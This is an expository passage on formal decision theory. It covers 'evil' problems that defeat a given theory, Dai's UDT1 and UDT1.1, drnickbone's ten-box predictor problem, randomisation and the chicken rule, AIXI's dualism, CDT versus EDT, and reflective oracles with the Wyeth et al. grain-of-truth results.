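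Requiring a decision theory to always win as much as any other agent is much stronger than requiring it to win as much as it can. For a simpler example, suppose that CDT agents in Newcomb's problem received $1 billion just for showing up. A TDT agent couldn't match them, but it should still take the $1,000,000 rather than settle for $1,000.

### Evil problems

Problem 1 does not work against every theory. If the predictor simulates a CDT agent, that agent takes both boxes, the large box is empty, and no player gets more than $1,000. CDT then does as well as any other theory. But a different payoff rule can make any theory lose. Suppose there are two actions, and let T be a program that follows the theory in question:

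```
def U():
    if A() == T(): return 1     # the second-best outcome
    return 2                    # the best outcome
```

A player running T always gets 1, and a program that takes the other action gets 2. (A similar problem by drnickbone, with ten boxes, targets agents that choose at random.) Researchers call this an "evil" problem and have restated it in the provability logic used for modal UDT, where a theory has a definite answer to every problem, even one that refers to that answer.

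The logic also allows an exact definition of fairness. Let a and b stand for the actions of two agents and O(a) and O(b) for the outcomes they get. A problem is "provably extensional" if this statement is provable:

```
(a ⇔ b)  ⇒  (O(a) ⇔ O(b))
```

Under this condition, agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The evil problem meets the condition because it compares the player's action directly with T's action, which is the same for every player. Fallenstein's earlier example, in which action 1 yields nothing if S proves that the agent does not take it, can fail the condition because two agents may take the same action even though S can prove this about only one of them.

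Therefore, no decision theory that this logic can express, including modal UDT, is best in every fair problem. This is compatible with the earlier result that modal UDT finds the best action in such problems if its axioms are strong enough.

The evil problem built around modal UDT shows how both results can hold. If the simulated agent takes action 1, adding the true axiom "T()=1" to the player's formal system lets the player prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome, so it takes action 2. This works because the player no longer runs the same program as the simulated agent. One can build a new evil problem around the strengthened agent, which would then need another axiom to get the best outcome.

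## Copies that are rewarded for choosing differently

The evil problem pays more to any program that acts differently from T, so only a player running T is bound to lose. If the payoff rule instead compares the player with a copy of itself, every deterministic program loses. Suppose that two exact copies each choose left or right without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match:

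```
def U():
    mine = A()
    theirs = A()
    return 10 if mine != theirs else 0
```

S proves that "mine" and "theirs" are equal, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. It therefore proves "A()=left ⇒ U()=0" and "A()=right ⇒ U()=0". Neither theorem is spurious, and a better search would not help. The match between the copies rules out the outcomes in which one player exploits the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it rules out the only outcomes with utility above zero.

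Two copies that each flip their own fair coin do better. Their choices differ half the time, so each gets $5 on average. This is the best probability to use, because if each copy goes left with probability q, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1/2. The coins have to be independent, because if both copies look at the same coin, they make the same choice again and get nothing.

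A proof-based agent can use a coin without ceasing to be a deterministic program, because the result of the flip can be an input:

```
def U():
    total = 0
    for mine in (heads, tails):
        for theirs in (heads, tails):
            if A(mine) != A(theirs): total = total + 10
    return total / 4
```

The policy "left on heads, right on tails" makes U return 5, and so does its reverse. The two policies that ignore the coin make U return 0.

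Talking to each other is not enough to let the copies choose differently, because copies that have received the same messages so far will send the same message next. Computer scientists face the same problem with networks of identical processes. A reader who worked on such networks pointed out that the processes can break the symmetry if they run at different times or have different places in the network. In a line of three, the middle process has two neighbours and the others have one.

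### Choosing for both labels at once

In Dai's 2010 version of the problem, a predictor tells each copy that it has been copied and numbers one copy 1 and the other 2. The policy "left if my number is 1, right if it is 2" then earns $10 every time. Dai noticed that his original UDT, now called UDT1, could miss this policy.

UDT1 looks for the best output for the input it has received, counting what each output implies about every other run of the program. Dai had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best overall policy. Whether they do here depends on what the copy numbered 1 can infer about the other copy if it goes left.

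- Suppose "A(1)=left" implies "A(2)=left". By symmetry, "A(1)=right" implies "A(2)=right". Both options then appear to pay nothing, although a policy that pays $10 exists.
- Suppose "A(1)=left" implies "A(2)=right". By symmetry, "A(1)=right" implies "A(2)=left". Both options then appear to pay $10, so the copy is indifferent and might as well go left. The copy numbered 2 reasons in the same way and also goes left, so both get nothing and the supposed implication is false.

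Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, sets the number aside at first and compares whole policies:

| Number 1 | Number 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | $0 |
| right | right | $0 |
| left | right | $10 |
| right | left | $10 |

Two policies still tie for best, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same comparison, break the tie the same way, and settle on the same row. Each then looks up its own number in that row.

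McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the two rules formally. Let E be a possible history of the programs that make up the world, and U(E) its utility. M is a function that gives the probability of each history on the assumption that the agent responds in a certain way. Each sum runs over all possible histories:

```
UDT1:    given the input x, choose the output y
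         that maximises   Σ M(x, y, E) · U(E)

UDT1.1:  choose the policy f
         that maximises   Σ M(f, E) · U(E),   then return f(x)
```

The first calculation in UDT1.1 does not involve x, so the agent can finish it before any input arrives. As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers the winning policy never has to calculate another expected utility. However, the list of candidates is longer. Two options and two numbers give four policies, but two options and twenty numbers give more than a million.

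Dai called M a "mathematical intuition", and neither rule specifies how it works. One participant in a later discussion used this freedom to defend UDT1. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to success if the copy numbered 1 goes left or the copy numbered 2 goes right, and probability 0 otherwise. A UDT1 agent with this M plays the game perfectly. A critic called this cheating because it writes the desired strategies into the intuition. The defender replied that it proves such an agent exists, and that Dai had never explained where the intuition comes from. Dai's argument does depend on M treating the two numbers symmetrically, which M need not do. But a designer who chooses M to fit the game has already compared the policies, whereas a UDT1.1 agent compares them itself.

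Proof-based agents have less freedom because S determines what they can infer. Two games between players who run the same program show where the change from UDT1 to UDT1.1 matters. In one, Alice and Bob each press button 1 or button 2. They get $100 each if both press 1, $200 each if both press 2, and nothing otherwise. UDT1 can solve this game because the players receive the same input, so S proves that their choices match and that pressing 2 pays $200.

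In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Each player gets $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. A UDT1 agent told to press 1 has to work out what pressing 1 would pay, but this also depends on what the same program does when told to press 2. UDT1.1 compares policies, including "press the button you are told to press", and finds that this one pays $500. The game is easy for CDT, since obeying pays $400 more if the other player obeys and $100 more if not.

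The participant who devised these games concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but does not help players choose between them. UDT1 can reach both equilibria in the first game but can miss the only equilibrium in the second.

### When the players sort the labels differently

UDT1.1 assumes that the players have the same source code and preferences. A reader asked what players without shared code would do if the predictor labelled them ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Each player could sort the labels and go left if its own came first, and right otherwise. But if one player puts spades first and the other puts clubs first, both go the same way.

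Other readers tried to find the natural order of the suits. One said spades conventionally come first, and another preferred alphabetical order, which puts clubs first. A third counted search results and found 4,090 for the list that starts with spades and 2,950 for the list that starts with clubs.

Even an unreliable convention is better than flipping a coin in a single game. Suppose the players share a convention with probability c, and otherwise their rules are unrelated. They succeed with probability c + (1 − c)/2, which is 70% if c is 0.4. Over many rounds, however, two fixed rules that clash lose every time, so a player whose main need is to win occasionally may prefer to flip a coin. If the players can read each other's code, they can agree on an order before they choose.

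Some readers thought Dai was making a simple game difficult. He had called the options A and B, and one reader felt that matching A to 1 and B to 2 was so natural that a copy would think of it too. Dai answered that anyone can see how to win this game. He wanted an algorithm that would solve it along with every other decision problem, and to know whether such an algorithm could rely only on logical correlations between copies.

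The example made him pessimistic that these correlations would produce a fair outcome for agents with different goals, since they can fail to produce the best outcome even for two copies with the same goal. A designer might have to specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then find a way to get them to join. One reader considered this easy if the agents can transfer utility to each other, but had given up on the case where they can't, because the literature contains many incompatible solutions.

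### The box that the simulation did not take

The differing-choices game becomes a prediction problem if one of the copies is inside a predictor. There are two boxes, one of which contains $100. The predictor has simulated the player in this same situation and put the money in the box that the simulation did not take:

```
def U():
    predicted = A()       # the simulation
    chosen = A()          # the player
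    return 100 if chosen != predicted else 0
```

A deterministic player always gets nothing, while a player who flips a fair coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee gets $50 on average. The coin must come from outside the program, because if the agent computes its "random" choice from its own source code, the simulation computes the same choice.

Nobody has an advantage here, because the predictor simulates whoever is playing. drnickbone made this point in defence of randomising, which cannot guarantee the money but does as well as any other strategy could. One reader went further and argued that a decision theory has to allow random choices because of problems like this one. Such problems are common in ordinary life, as when a thief tries to guess the combination someone chose for a safe, or guards try to guess which way a prisoner will run.

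In another discussion, two participants distinguished a deterministic version of UDT from a randomising one. A randomising agent is equivalent to a deterministic agent that can flip a fair coin as often as it likes without penalty. One participant did not know which version described humans. The other agreed that the versions differ but thought the difference hardly mattered in the usual problems, except for the absent-minded driver problem.

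In that problem, a driver has to take the second of two exits to get home, but can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. In a common version, taking the first exit scores 0, taking the second scores 4, and driving past both scores 1. A program that always exits gets 0, and one that never exits gets 1. A driver who stays on the road with probability 2/3 at each exit averages 4/3. The decisions at the two exits are two runs of the same program with the same input, and the driver gains by having the runs differ. The driver needs to flip a coin separately at each exit, because using one flip for both would make the two decisions the same, and the average could not exceed 1.

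Agents can want randomness but have no source of it, so the participants considered marking the points in a problem where an agent may flip a fresh coin. One participant thought an agent without a coin was no more artificial than Newcomb's problem.

### Ten boxes and a tie

Randomising protects a player from a predictor that simulates that player, but drnickbone's ten-box problem, which he published with Problem 1, defeats this protection. One of ten numbered boxes contains $1,000,000, and the player may take only one box. Beforehand, the predictor ran several simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it chose the one with the lowest number.

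A TDT agent's probabilities of taking the ten boxes add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10. The money is in the box that the simulated agent is least likely to take, and a TDT player takes that box with the same probability as the simulated agent. Its chance of winning is therefore at most 10%, and it reaches this limit only by taking every box with probability 1/10. If it always took the same box, it would never win, because the money would be in another one.

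When a TDT agent gives every box an equal chance, all ten boxes tie and the money goes into box 1. A player who follows another theory can work this out and take box 1, winning $1,000,000 for certain, while a TDT player averages $100,000. With n boxes, the TDT player's best chance of winning is 1/n, and the other player still wins every time.

The rival is certain to win because of the rule for ties. If the predictor broke ties at random, no box would be better than any other, and every player would win 10% of the time. One reader noticed that the tie rule makes the outcome very sensitive to small changes. If TDT agents lower their probability of choosing box 7 by one part in a billion, the predictor puts the million in box 7.

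drnickbone considered using this sensitivity against rivals. TDT agents could pick the box to disfavour by a computation that they and the predictor can do but their rivals can't. A rival that saw ten apparently equal probabilities would take box 1 and would usually be wrong. At best this cuts the rival's chance to about 10%. It does nothing for the TDT player, whose own chance falls very slightly below 10%. A predictor that estimates the probabilities from repeated runs would also need a great many runs to detect the difference.

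### Favourite numbers and unlucky numbers

A TDT player can improve its chances by differing slightly from the simulated agent. One reader proposed adding a random bit to the source code of every TDT agent before it meets the problem. Agents with bit 0 always take box 1, and agents with bit 1 always take box 2. If the simulated agent has bit 0, it never takes boxes 2 to 10, so the money goes into box 2. If it has bit 1, the money goes into box 1. The player wins whenever its bit differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time. A rival who does not know the simulated agent's bit can do no better than guess between boxes 1 and 2, so it also wins half the time.

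drnickbone worked out several schemes of this kind in a later post on sneaky strategies for TDT agents. Instead of adding a bit, an agent can compute one from its existing source code with a hash function, which turns any text into a short, random-looking string of bits. The first bit determines the agent's favourite number, 1 or 2.

The predictor can defeat this by simulating a "new-born" agent that has not yet received its bit. Over many runs, such an agent takes boxes 1 and 2 equally often and never takes the others, so the money goes into box 3. TDT agents that follow their favourite number then win nothing, while a rival who understands the set-up wins by taking box 3. The predictor can also defeat the strategy by pooling its results over many randomly chosen TDT agents. Those agents can then do no better than choose evenly among the boxes, which gives each a 10% chance of winning and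 lets any rival win by taking box 1.

Suppose that the predictor instead announces the exact source code of the agent it simulated, having shown that agent the same announcement. If the player sees its own code, it knows nothing distinguishes it from the simulation. Its best strategy is to choose each box with equal probability, which wins 10% of the time. If the player sees different code, it knows that the simulated agent recognised its own code and chose evenly, so the money is in box 1 and the player takes it.

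In another variant, which came from a reader's different interpretation of the announcement, the predictor draws a new agent each time. The player sees the simulated agent's code, but the simulated agent saw the code of a third agent. One of the reader's schemes gives the player about a 55% chance of success. The player takes its favourite box if its favourite number differs from the simulated agent's. Otherwise it chooses almost evenly, with a very slight preference for its favourite.

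drnickbone found a better scheme based on unlucky numbers. Each agent computes a number from 1 to 10 from its source code and arranges to take the box with that number slightly less often than any other. The money is then always in the box with the simulated agent's unlucky number, and the player can compute that number from the announcement. If the predictor bases its prediction on a single pairing of agents, the rule is:

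- If the two unlucky numbers differ, take the simulated agent's with probability 1 − ε, never take your own, and share the remaining ε among the other eight boxes.
- If they are the same, take that box with probability 1/10 − ε and share the rest equally among the other nine.

Here ε is a very small number. The unlucky numbers differ nine times out of ten, and the player then wins almost every time. When they match, it wins about 10% of the time, so its overall chance of winning is about 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%.

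If the predictor averages over many pairings, the player can take the shared unlucky box with probability 1 − ε when the numbers match, which raises its chance to almost 100%. The average stays low as long as the player avoids its own unlucky number in the other cases.

| What the predictor does | TDT player's chance | Best chance for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates an agent with a favourite number and keeps its code secret | 50% | 50% |
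| Pools many TDT agents, who all choose evenly | 10% | 100% |
| Announces code that matches the player's | 10% | 100% |
| Announces code that differs from the player's | 100% | 100% |
| Shows each agent new code and uses one pairing | about 91% | 100% |
| Shows each agent new code and averages many pairings | almost 100% | 100% |

The strategies work by making agents with the same theory behave differently, so they don't help a player whose exact code and information are in the simulation. They also depend on details of the announcement that the original problem doesn't specify. A TDT agent would have to notice which variant it faces, and the right response to one variant can be worthless in another.

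drnickbone also considered a more aggressive plan, in which TDT agents give up large sums to stop rivals from earning more than they do. The agents would hope that their theory then spreads and serves their goals in the long run. He found the plan rather unfriendly. It also cannot ensure that TDT is never beaten, because TDT would still lose its own evil problem.

### Noise in place of the chicken rule

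The proposal to replace the chicken rule with a tiny chance of malfunction fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the two copies malfunction independently. It at first seems to work in Newcomb's problem.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* reached this idea by asking when a conditional "P ⇒ Q" should count as silly. Suppose P and Q both depend on a variable x, and the conditional holds for every x. It is silly if P is false for every x, because we then learn nothing from it about what follows from P. To prevent this, the reader suggested letting x be a source of randomness that very occasionally makes the agent act at random.

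After Slepnev objected that the copies would have to malfunction together, the reader refined the proposal. The agent would assume, only for its proofs, that each agent has a small, independent probability p of being replaced by a program that acts at random. It would look for proofs that the probability of an outcome, given an action, approaches 1 as p approaches 0.

The reader tried this on Newcomb's problem. Suppose S has proved that A almost certainly takes both boxes. An ordinary proof-based agent could use a proof of A()=2 to show that action 1 pays nothing. In the reader's calculation, A and the world program U each go wrong with probability p, and a program that goes wrong picks between two results with equal probability.

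1. A returns 1 only if a random program replaces it and happens to pick 1. The probability of this is p/2.
2. For U to return 0 as well, U must also go wrong and pick 0. The probability of both events is p/2 × p/2 = p²/4.
3. Dividing by p/2 gives Pr[U()=0 | A()=1] = p/2, which approaches 0.
4. U returns 1,000,000 together with A()=1 if A goes wrong and U does not, or if both go wrong and U happens to pick that amount. The probability is (p/2)(1 − p) + p²/4.
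5. Dividing by p/2 gives Pr[U()=1000000 | A()=1] = 1 − p/2, which approaches 1.

The agent believes the conditional whose probability approaches 1, so it takes only the large box. This contradicts the supposition that it almost certainly takes both, so the spurious proof fails.

Slepnev asked what the event "A()=1" meant. U calls A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice, and the calculation treats the two calls as one. The method works if a random program always replaces both calls together, but Slepnev thought this assumed too much. He did not think it would work at all if the replacements were independent.

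His claim holds when p is 1%, for example. Suppose A normally takes both boxes. A player who takes only the large box must then be a random replacement, but the prediction comes from a separate run, which returns 1 with probability 0.5%. Taking only the large box is therefore worth $5,000 on average, and taking both is worth $6,000. If A normally takes only the large box, the averages are $995,000 and $996,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more in either case, which is CDT's reasoning.

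The reader replied that a proof about Newcomb's problem works only if S can verify that the two calls match, and that S might then treat them as a single routine. But someone still has to decide which parts of the world the noise affects. In Nesov's version of the problem, the designer must already know that A and the predictor's program, A2, match in order to replace them together.

Slepnev later put the objection as a question about how many random variables the world contains. If both instances of the agent refer to the same one, the problem statement already specifies where the agent's copies are, which the agent was supposed to discover through proof search. If each instance has its own, the noise gives no information about how one instance's choice relates to the other's, so the agent faces the same logical question as before.

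The reader hoped to identify agents automatically, as the parts of the world whose behaviour is not immediately predictable. Slepnev wanted an exact definition that did not rely on the agent's fuzzy judgement, because the aim was still to define optimisation mathematically. Another participant argued that every physical agent has some independent noise in its output, and that a decision theory that can't handle this noise is useless in our universe. Slepnev agreed that the world is noisy but thought this was no problem for proof-based agents, because an agent can prove that its return value is correlated with what a slightly unreliable machine does. He doubted only that a designer could rely on the noise to remove spurious proofs.

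This method therefore needs noise that affects both runs together in Newcomb's problem, but separate coin flips for each copy in the differing-choices game. GroundedFairBot uses randomness to end a chain of simulations, by having a small chance of cooperating immediately. With randomised oracles, the oracle flips the coins instead of the agents.

### Predictors that penalise a distribution

The person who proposed identifying agents by their origin also used random choice to answer an evil problem built around XDT. An XDT agent with a source of random bits could choose each option with equal probability, so no player could do better than another by avoiding the simulated agent's choice.

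V_V objected that a predictor can also calculate the probability that an agent will make each choice, and can penalise any particular set of probabilities. The answer to this objection depends on whose probabilities the predictor measures.

If the predictor copies the player, runs the copy many times and penalises one distribution of choices named in advance, the player can avoid the penalty by choosing with different probabilities. For example, if the predictor fines anyone who goes left exactly half the time, a player who goes left 60% of the time pays nothing.

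If the predictor measures a simulated XDT agent instead, it can penalise players for choices that agent is likely to make. If the XDT agent makes every choice equally likely, all players face the same penalty. This answer does not cover the ten-box problem, where the tie rule makes another player certain to win if the XDT agent chooses evenly.

A harder problem combines the two measurements. The predictor runs many copies of the player and many copies of an XDT agent, and penalises the player if their distributions of choices are close. Identifying the forbidden distribution does not help an XDT player, because whenever its own distribution changes, the forbidden one changes to match.

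The proposer's solution is for the precursor to give the agent a secret random "password" before the predictor copies the agent. All copies of the player share this password, but nothing else in the world can access it, including the predictor's separate XDT simulation. The player can use the password to decide how often to go left. Suppose that the player and the simulated agent use different passwords to pick this frequency uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, and that the predictor penalises frequencies within one percentage point of each other. The player is then penalised only about 2% of the time.

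A password does not help two copies that are rewarded for choosing differently, since both have it. They need random bits that they do not share, or labels such as Dai's.

V_V thought hiding the password defeated the purpose of having a predictor. The proposer disagreed, because the aim was a theory that is optimal in as wide a natural class of problems as possible. Problems with secret passwords form a wider class than the action-determined problems in which CDT is optimal, and still include Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a copy of the player that has the same password, so its prediction still matches the player's choice.

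## Agents modelled as separate from their environment

In many standard models, the whole agent is outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent "dualistic" and compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. The player never has to reason about himself, because he is not in the game. Treating the agent as separate is harmless for a chess program, but it causes trouble when the world contains a copy of the agent, because the model then puts the copy inside the world and the agent outside it.

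### Why AIXI never considers its own copy

The best-known dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is an idealised learner that does not know which environment it is in. In each round it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Every environment it considers is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. A program that is n bits long has a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count for more. AIXI chooses as follows:

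1. Discard every program whose output conflicts with what has happened so far.
2. For each possible action, calculate the expected total reward over the remaining rounds, using the weights of the programs that are left and assuming the best choice in every later round.
3. Take the action with the highest total.

No computer could carry out step 2 exactly, however fast it was. Suppose a computer could calculate AIXI's predictions and there were only two possible observations. A short program could then run the same calculation and always return the observation that AIXI considers less likely. This program would be one of the environments that AIXI considers, and AIXI would mispredict it in every round. That contradicts the guarantee, which follows from AIXI's weights, that it eventually predicts any such program well. AIXI's predictions are therefore not computable. As Demski and Garrabrant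 point out, AIXI has more computational power than the environments it considers, all of which are computable.

None of these environments contains an exact copy of AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and a program that contained a copy would have to compute what AIXI does. If AIXI plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, none of its hypotheses describes the opponent exactly.

AIXI may still predict the copy fairly well. Demski and Garrabrant note that its predictions are never much worse than those of any computable predictor, and that the shortfall has a limit set by that predictor's starting weight. The known results about how well AIXI *acts* are weaker, because they assume that the true environment is one of those it considers. Over many rounds, AIXI could learn to cooperate. The copies always make the same move, so once they have tried both moves, a short program that gives a reward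 of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting fits everything they have seen. But AIXI would have to learn this from earlier rounds, so it couldn't do so in a single game.

Demski and Garrabrant are mainly concerned that AIXI has to be much larger than the world it learns about. A realistic agent is smaller than its world, which leaves room for copies of it elsewhere. Its action may then be an input to the world at several points. Depending on where the agent draws the boundary around itself, it may think it controls both copies or only one.

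### One node or two

In causal decision theory, the boundary appears in the causal graph, as the node that the agent sets when it evaluates an action. Soares and Fallenstein draw two graphs of the Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies. Here "mine" is the agent's move, "theirs" is the copy's move, and U is the agent's payoff:

```
causal graph:     mine   →  U
                  theirs →  U

logical graph:    A()  →  mine    →  U
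                  A()  →  theirs  →  U
```

In the first graph, the agent can change only its own move. In the second, it can change A(), the output of the program that both players run, and both moves change with it:

| What the agent sets | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its own move, while the copy cooperates with probability p** | 3p | 4p + 1 | defect |
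| **The output of the shared program** | 3 | 1 | cooperate |

The game and payoffs are the same in both rows. The agent defects if the person who drew the graph marked only one move as the agent's, and cooperates if that person marked both.

For a CDT agent, the answer also depends on when it decides. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that can rewrite itself both before and after someone copies it. Before the copying, rewriting itself to cooperate would cause both players to cooperate. The agent expects a payoff of 3 from this change and 1 from staying as it is, so it rewrites itself. If it missed this chance, it would refuse to make the same change after the copying, because changing one program would no longer have a causal effect on the other. It would expect its copy to take advantage of the change.

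An opponent who keeps an old copy of the agent's source code can profit from this. In another version of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, the blackmailer bases his prediction on the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself to refuse before he decides whether to threaten it. But a CDT agent can no longer affect the old code, so it sees no benefit in rewriting itself, and it pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. It might spend up to $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying.

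The logical graph gives better results in these cases, but somebody has to draw it, and finding every exact copy of the agent would not be enough to do so. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The right graph links the opponent's move to both A() and a source of randomness, but a search for exact copies would miss the link to A().

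It is even less clear what should happen to programs that never mention the agent, such as those of players who rely on a rough model of it. If we change the output of A() in the graph, some of these programs should presumably change their output too, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no satisfactory rule for deciding which ones.

### Surgery from the inside

Proof-based agents don't need anyone to identify their copies for them, and they can also handle the opponent that matches the agent's action 80% of the time. If U gives the expected payoff, S proves "A()=C ⇒ U()=2.4" and "A()=D ⇒ U()=1.8", and the agent cooperates.

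In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov compared the chicken rule to surgery on the world program. A designer could also give S a consistent theory of what follows from each action by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse. But the designer would have to replace every instance of the agent, and finding them all would require solving the problem that the surgery was meant to solve.

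Nesov tentatively suggested that the agent could perform this operation itself, by deciding to become incomprehensible to S. The chicken rule does roughly this. The rule is part of the agent's code, so every exact copy contains it, and all the copies become unpredictable to S together without anyone having to find them. This is delicate. S cannot prove that the two agents that check their actions in different orders make matching moves, even though each is unpredictable to S.

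### Actions as evidence

Another approach keeps probabilities and puts the agent inside the model. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment with a hidden state, s, that contains facts the agent does not know about itself. This state influences both the agent's actions and its observations. When similar agents run the same source code, each meets what Everitt et al. call "echoes" of its own decision making.

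An action in this model both affects the world and provides evidence about the hidden state. CDT uses only the effects. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), also uses the evidence, and so recommends the action that would be the best news. If a is an action, e an observation and u(e) its utility, the two rules are:

```
CDT:  choose a to maximise   Σ  P(s)     · P(e | s, a) · u(e)
EDT:  choose a to maximise   Σ  P(s | a) · P(e | s, a) · u(e)
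```

The sums run over all hidden states and observations. The rules differ only in the first factor, the probability of the hidden state before or after taking the action into account.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players run the same program, which either cooperates or defects, and the agent considers the two equally likely. EDT cannot evaluate an action with probability zero, so Everitt and colleagues require every action to be possible in the model. Suppose, then, that each player independently departs from its program 1% of the time. If the agent cooperates, both players are probably running the cooperative program, so EDT values cooperating at about 2.94 and defecting at about 1.08. CDT keeps the chance that the copy cooperates at one half whichever action the agent takes, so it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3.

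EDT's answer depends on what the agent believes about itself beforehand. If the agent is 99.99% sure that the shared program defects, then its cooperating would probably be a mistake, which the copy is unlikely to make at the same time. Cooperating is then worth about 0.06 and defecting about 1.04, so the agent defects. The proposal to replace the chicken rule with independent malfunctions failed for the same reason.

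Everitt and colleagues extend CDT and EDT to agents that act many times. They fix the length of the agent's life in advance, because an agent whose planning horizon keeps moving may abandon its own plans. CDT has one natural extension, but EDT has two, because the agent can update its beliefs either on its next action or on its whole policy.

Their version of a standard objection to EDT illustrates the difference. A parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. Petting a kitten is enjoyable and harmless, so CDT recommends it, but it is also evidence of infection, so EDT advises against it. Suppose the agent will meet the kitten tomorrow and has another decision to make today. If it updates on its whole policy, it already counts a plan to pet the kitten as evidence of infection, whereas if it updates only on its next action, it does not yet do so.

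A predictor can use this weakness to take an EDT agent's money. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent will lose $150 million if there is a scandal at a company it has invested in, which has a probability of 0.4%. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly from its source code. The researcher asks for $100 million, and explains that he sends this request only in two cases:

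- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

Once the request arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so the agent pays $100 million to avoid the news that it has lost $150 million. The payment does not affect whether there is a scandal. Agents that pay lose $100.2 million on average, while agents that refuse lose $0.6 million. The researcher keeps the payment, so the agent is exploited in the everyday sense.

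### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

An agent that tries to predict its copy by running it never finishes. A halting oracle does not help, because it cannot answer every question about programs that use it. A stronger oracle can answer those questions, but not every question about programs that use the stronger oracle, and the same problem recurs at every level. Slepnev's agent avoids this difficulty by asking only about proof searches. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a more direct solution, the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

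Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a general definition. The programs may flip coins, so the questions are about probabilities. For a program T that always stops, an agent can ask whether T returns C with a probability above some number p. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This exception prevents contradictions, as in the case of a program that asks about itself and does the opposite:

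```
def T():
    if oracle("T returns C with probability above 1/2"): return D
    return C
```

The oracle can't always give the same answer, because T would always return D if the answer were always yes and always return C if it were always no, and either answer would then be wrong. The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, so T returns C with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

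An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions. It cannot simply calculate both expected payoffs and compare them, because if they are equal, no number of decimal places will prove it. Instead, it scales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and describes a program that returns C with probability

```
½ · (1 + value of C − value of D)
```

It then asks whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is yes if C is better and no if D is better. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either choice is fine.

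In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dividing the payoffs by 5 puts them between 0 and 1. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p/5 and defecting is worth (4p + 1)/5. The formula then gives a value between 0.3 (when p is 1) and 0.4 (when p is 0). The oracle always answers no, so the agent defects. Its exact copy does the same, and each gets a payoff of 1 before scaling.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that, for any computable game, there are programs with a reflective oracle that form a Nash equilibrium. Each program can refer to all the others through quining, without having to run them. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

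The agent reasons about a world that fully includes its copy, and it can find out exactly how likely the copy is to cooperate. But the definition of a game still treats the agent's own move separately. Players who move at the same time choose independently, given what has happened so far, and the agent holds the copy's probability of cooperating fixed while it varies its own move. Slepnev's agent with an ordinary halting oracle cooperates in the same game because it compares only outcomes in which the two moves match.

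Independence helps when copies are rewarded for choosing differently. In the only equilibrium where both copies use the same strategy, each goes left with probability 1/2. The oracle gives each copy independent random answers, so one can go left while the other does not.

### Learning how the copy plays

A Nash equilibrium describes players who already know each other's strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked how players could learn those strategies. They showed that players in an endlessly repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

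This condition is hard to meet when every player is choosing a best reply. Suppose player 1 considers a list of strategies that player 2 might follow, and the list omits player 2's best reply to its own beliefs. We can add it, but this changes player 1's beliefs and so may change player 1's best reply, which may be missing from player 2's list. Adding that one may change player 2's best reply, leaving the first list incomplete again. A solution needs a list that already contains the best replies of players who expect their opponents to follow a strategy on it.

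Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each allowed strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, and defects permanently once either player has defected. If a player expects the other to defect first in round 10, the best reply is to defect in round 9, which is also one of the allowed strategies. A player who expects the other never to defect first can cooperate forever. With the payoffs used here, cooperating forever is worthwhile if a payoff in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now.

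Exact copies can cooperate in a repeated game, but the threat of retaliation is enough to explain their cooperation. Two unrelated programs with the same expectations would cooperate too. If the copies know which round is the last, the threat disappears in that round and they defect.

Finding a much larger list took 22 years. The list of Wyeth and colleagues contains every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can follow, which includes all computable strategies. The oracle makes it possible to work out a best reply to beliefs about the whole list, and this best reply is itself on the list. The paper proves two main results about learning:

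- In a repeated game with known, computable payoffs, players who always choose the best action by their own beliefs eventually play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium.
- If the players do not know the game, they can use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply then approaches 1.

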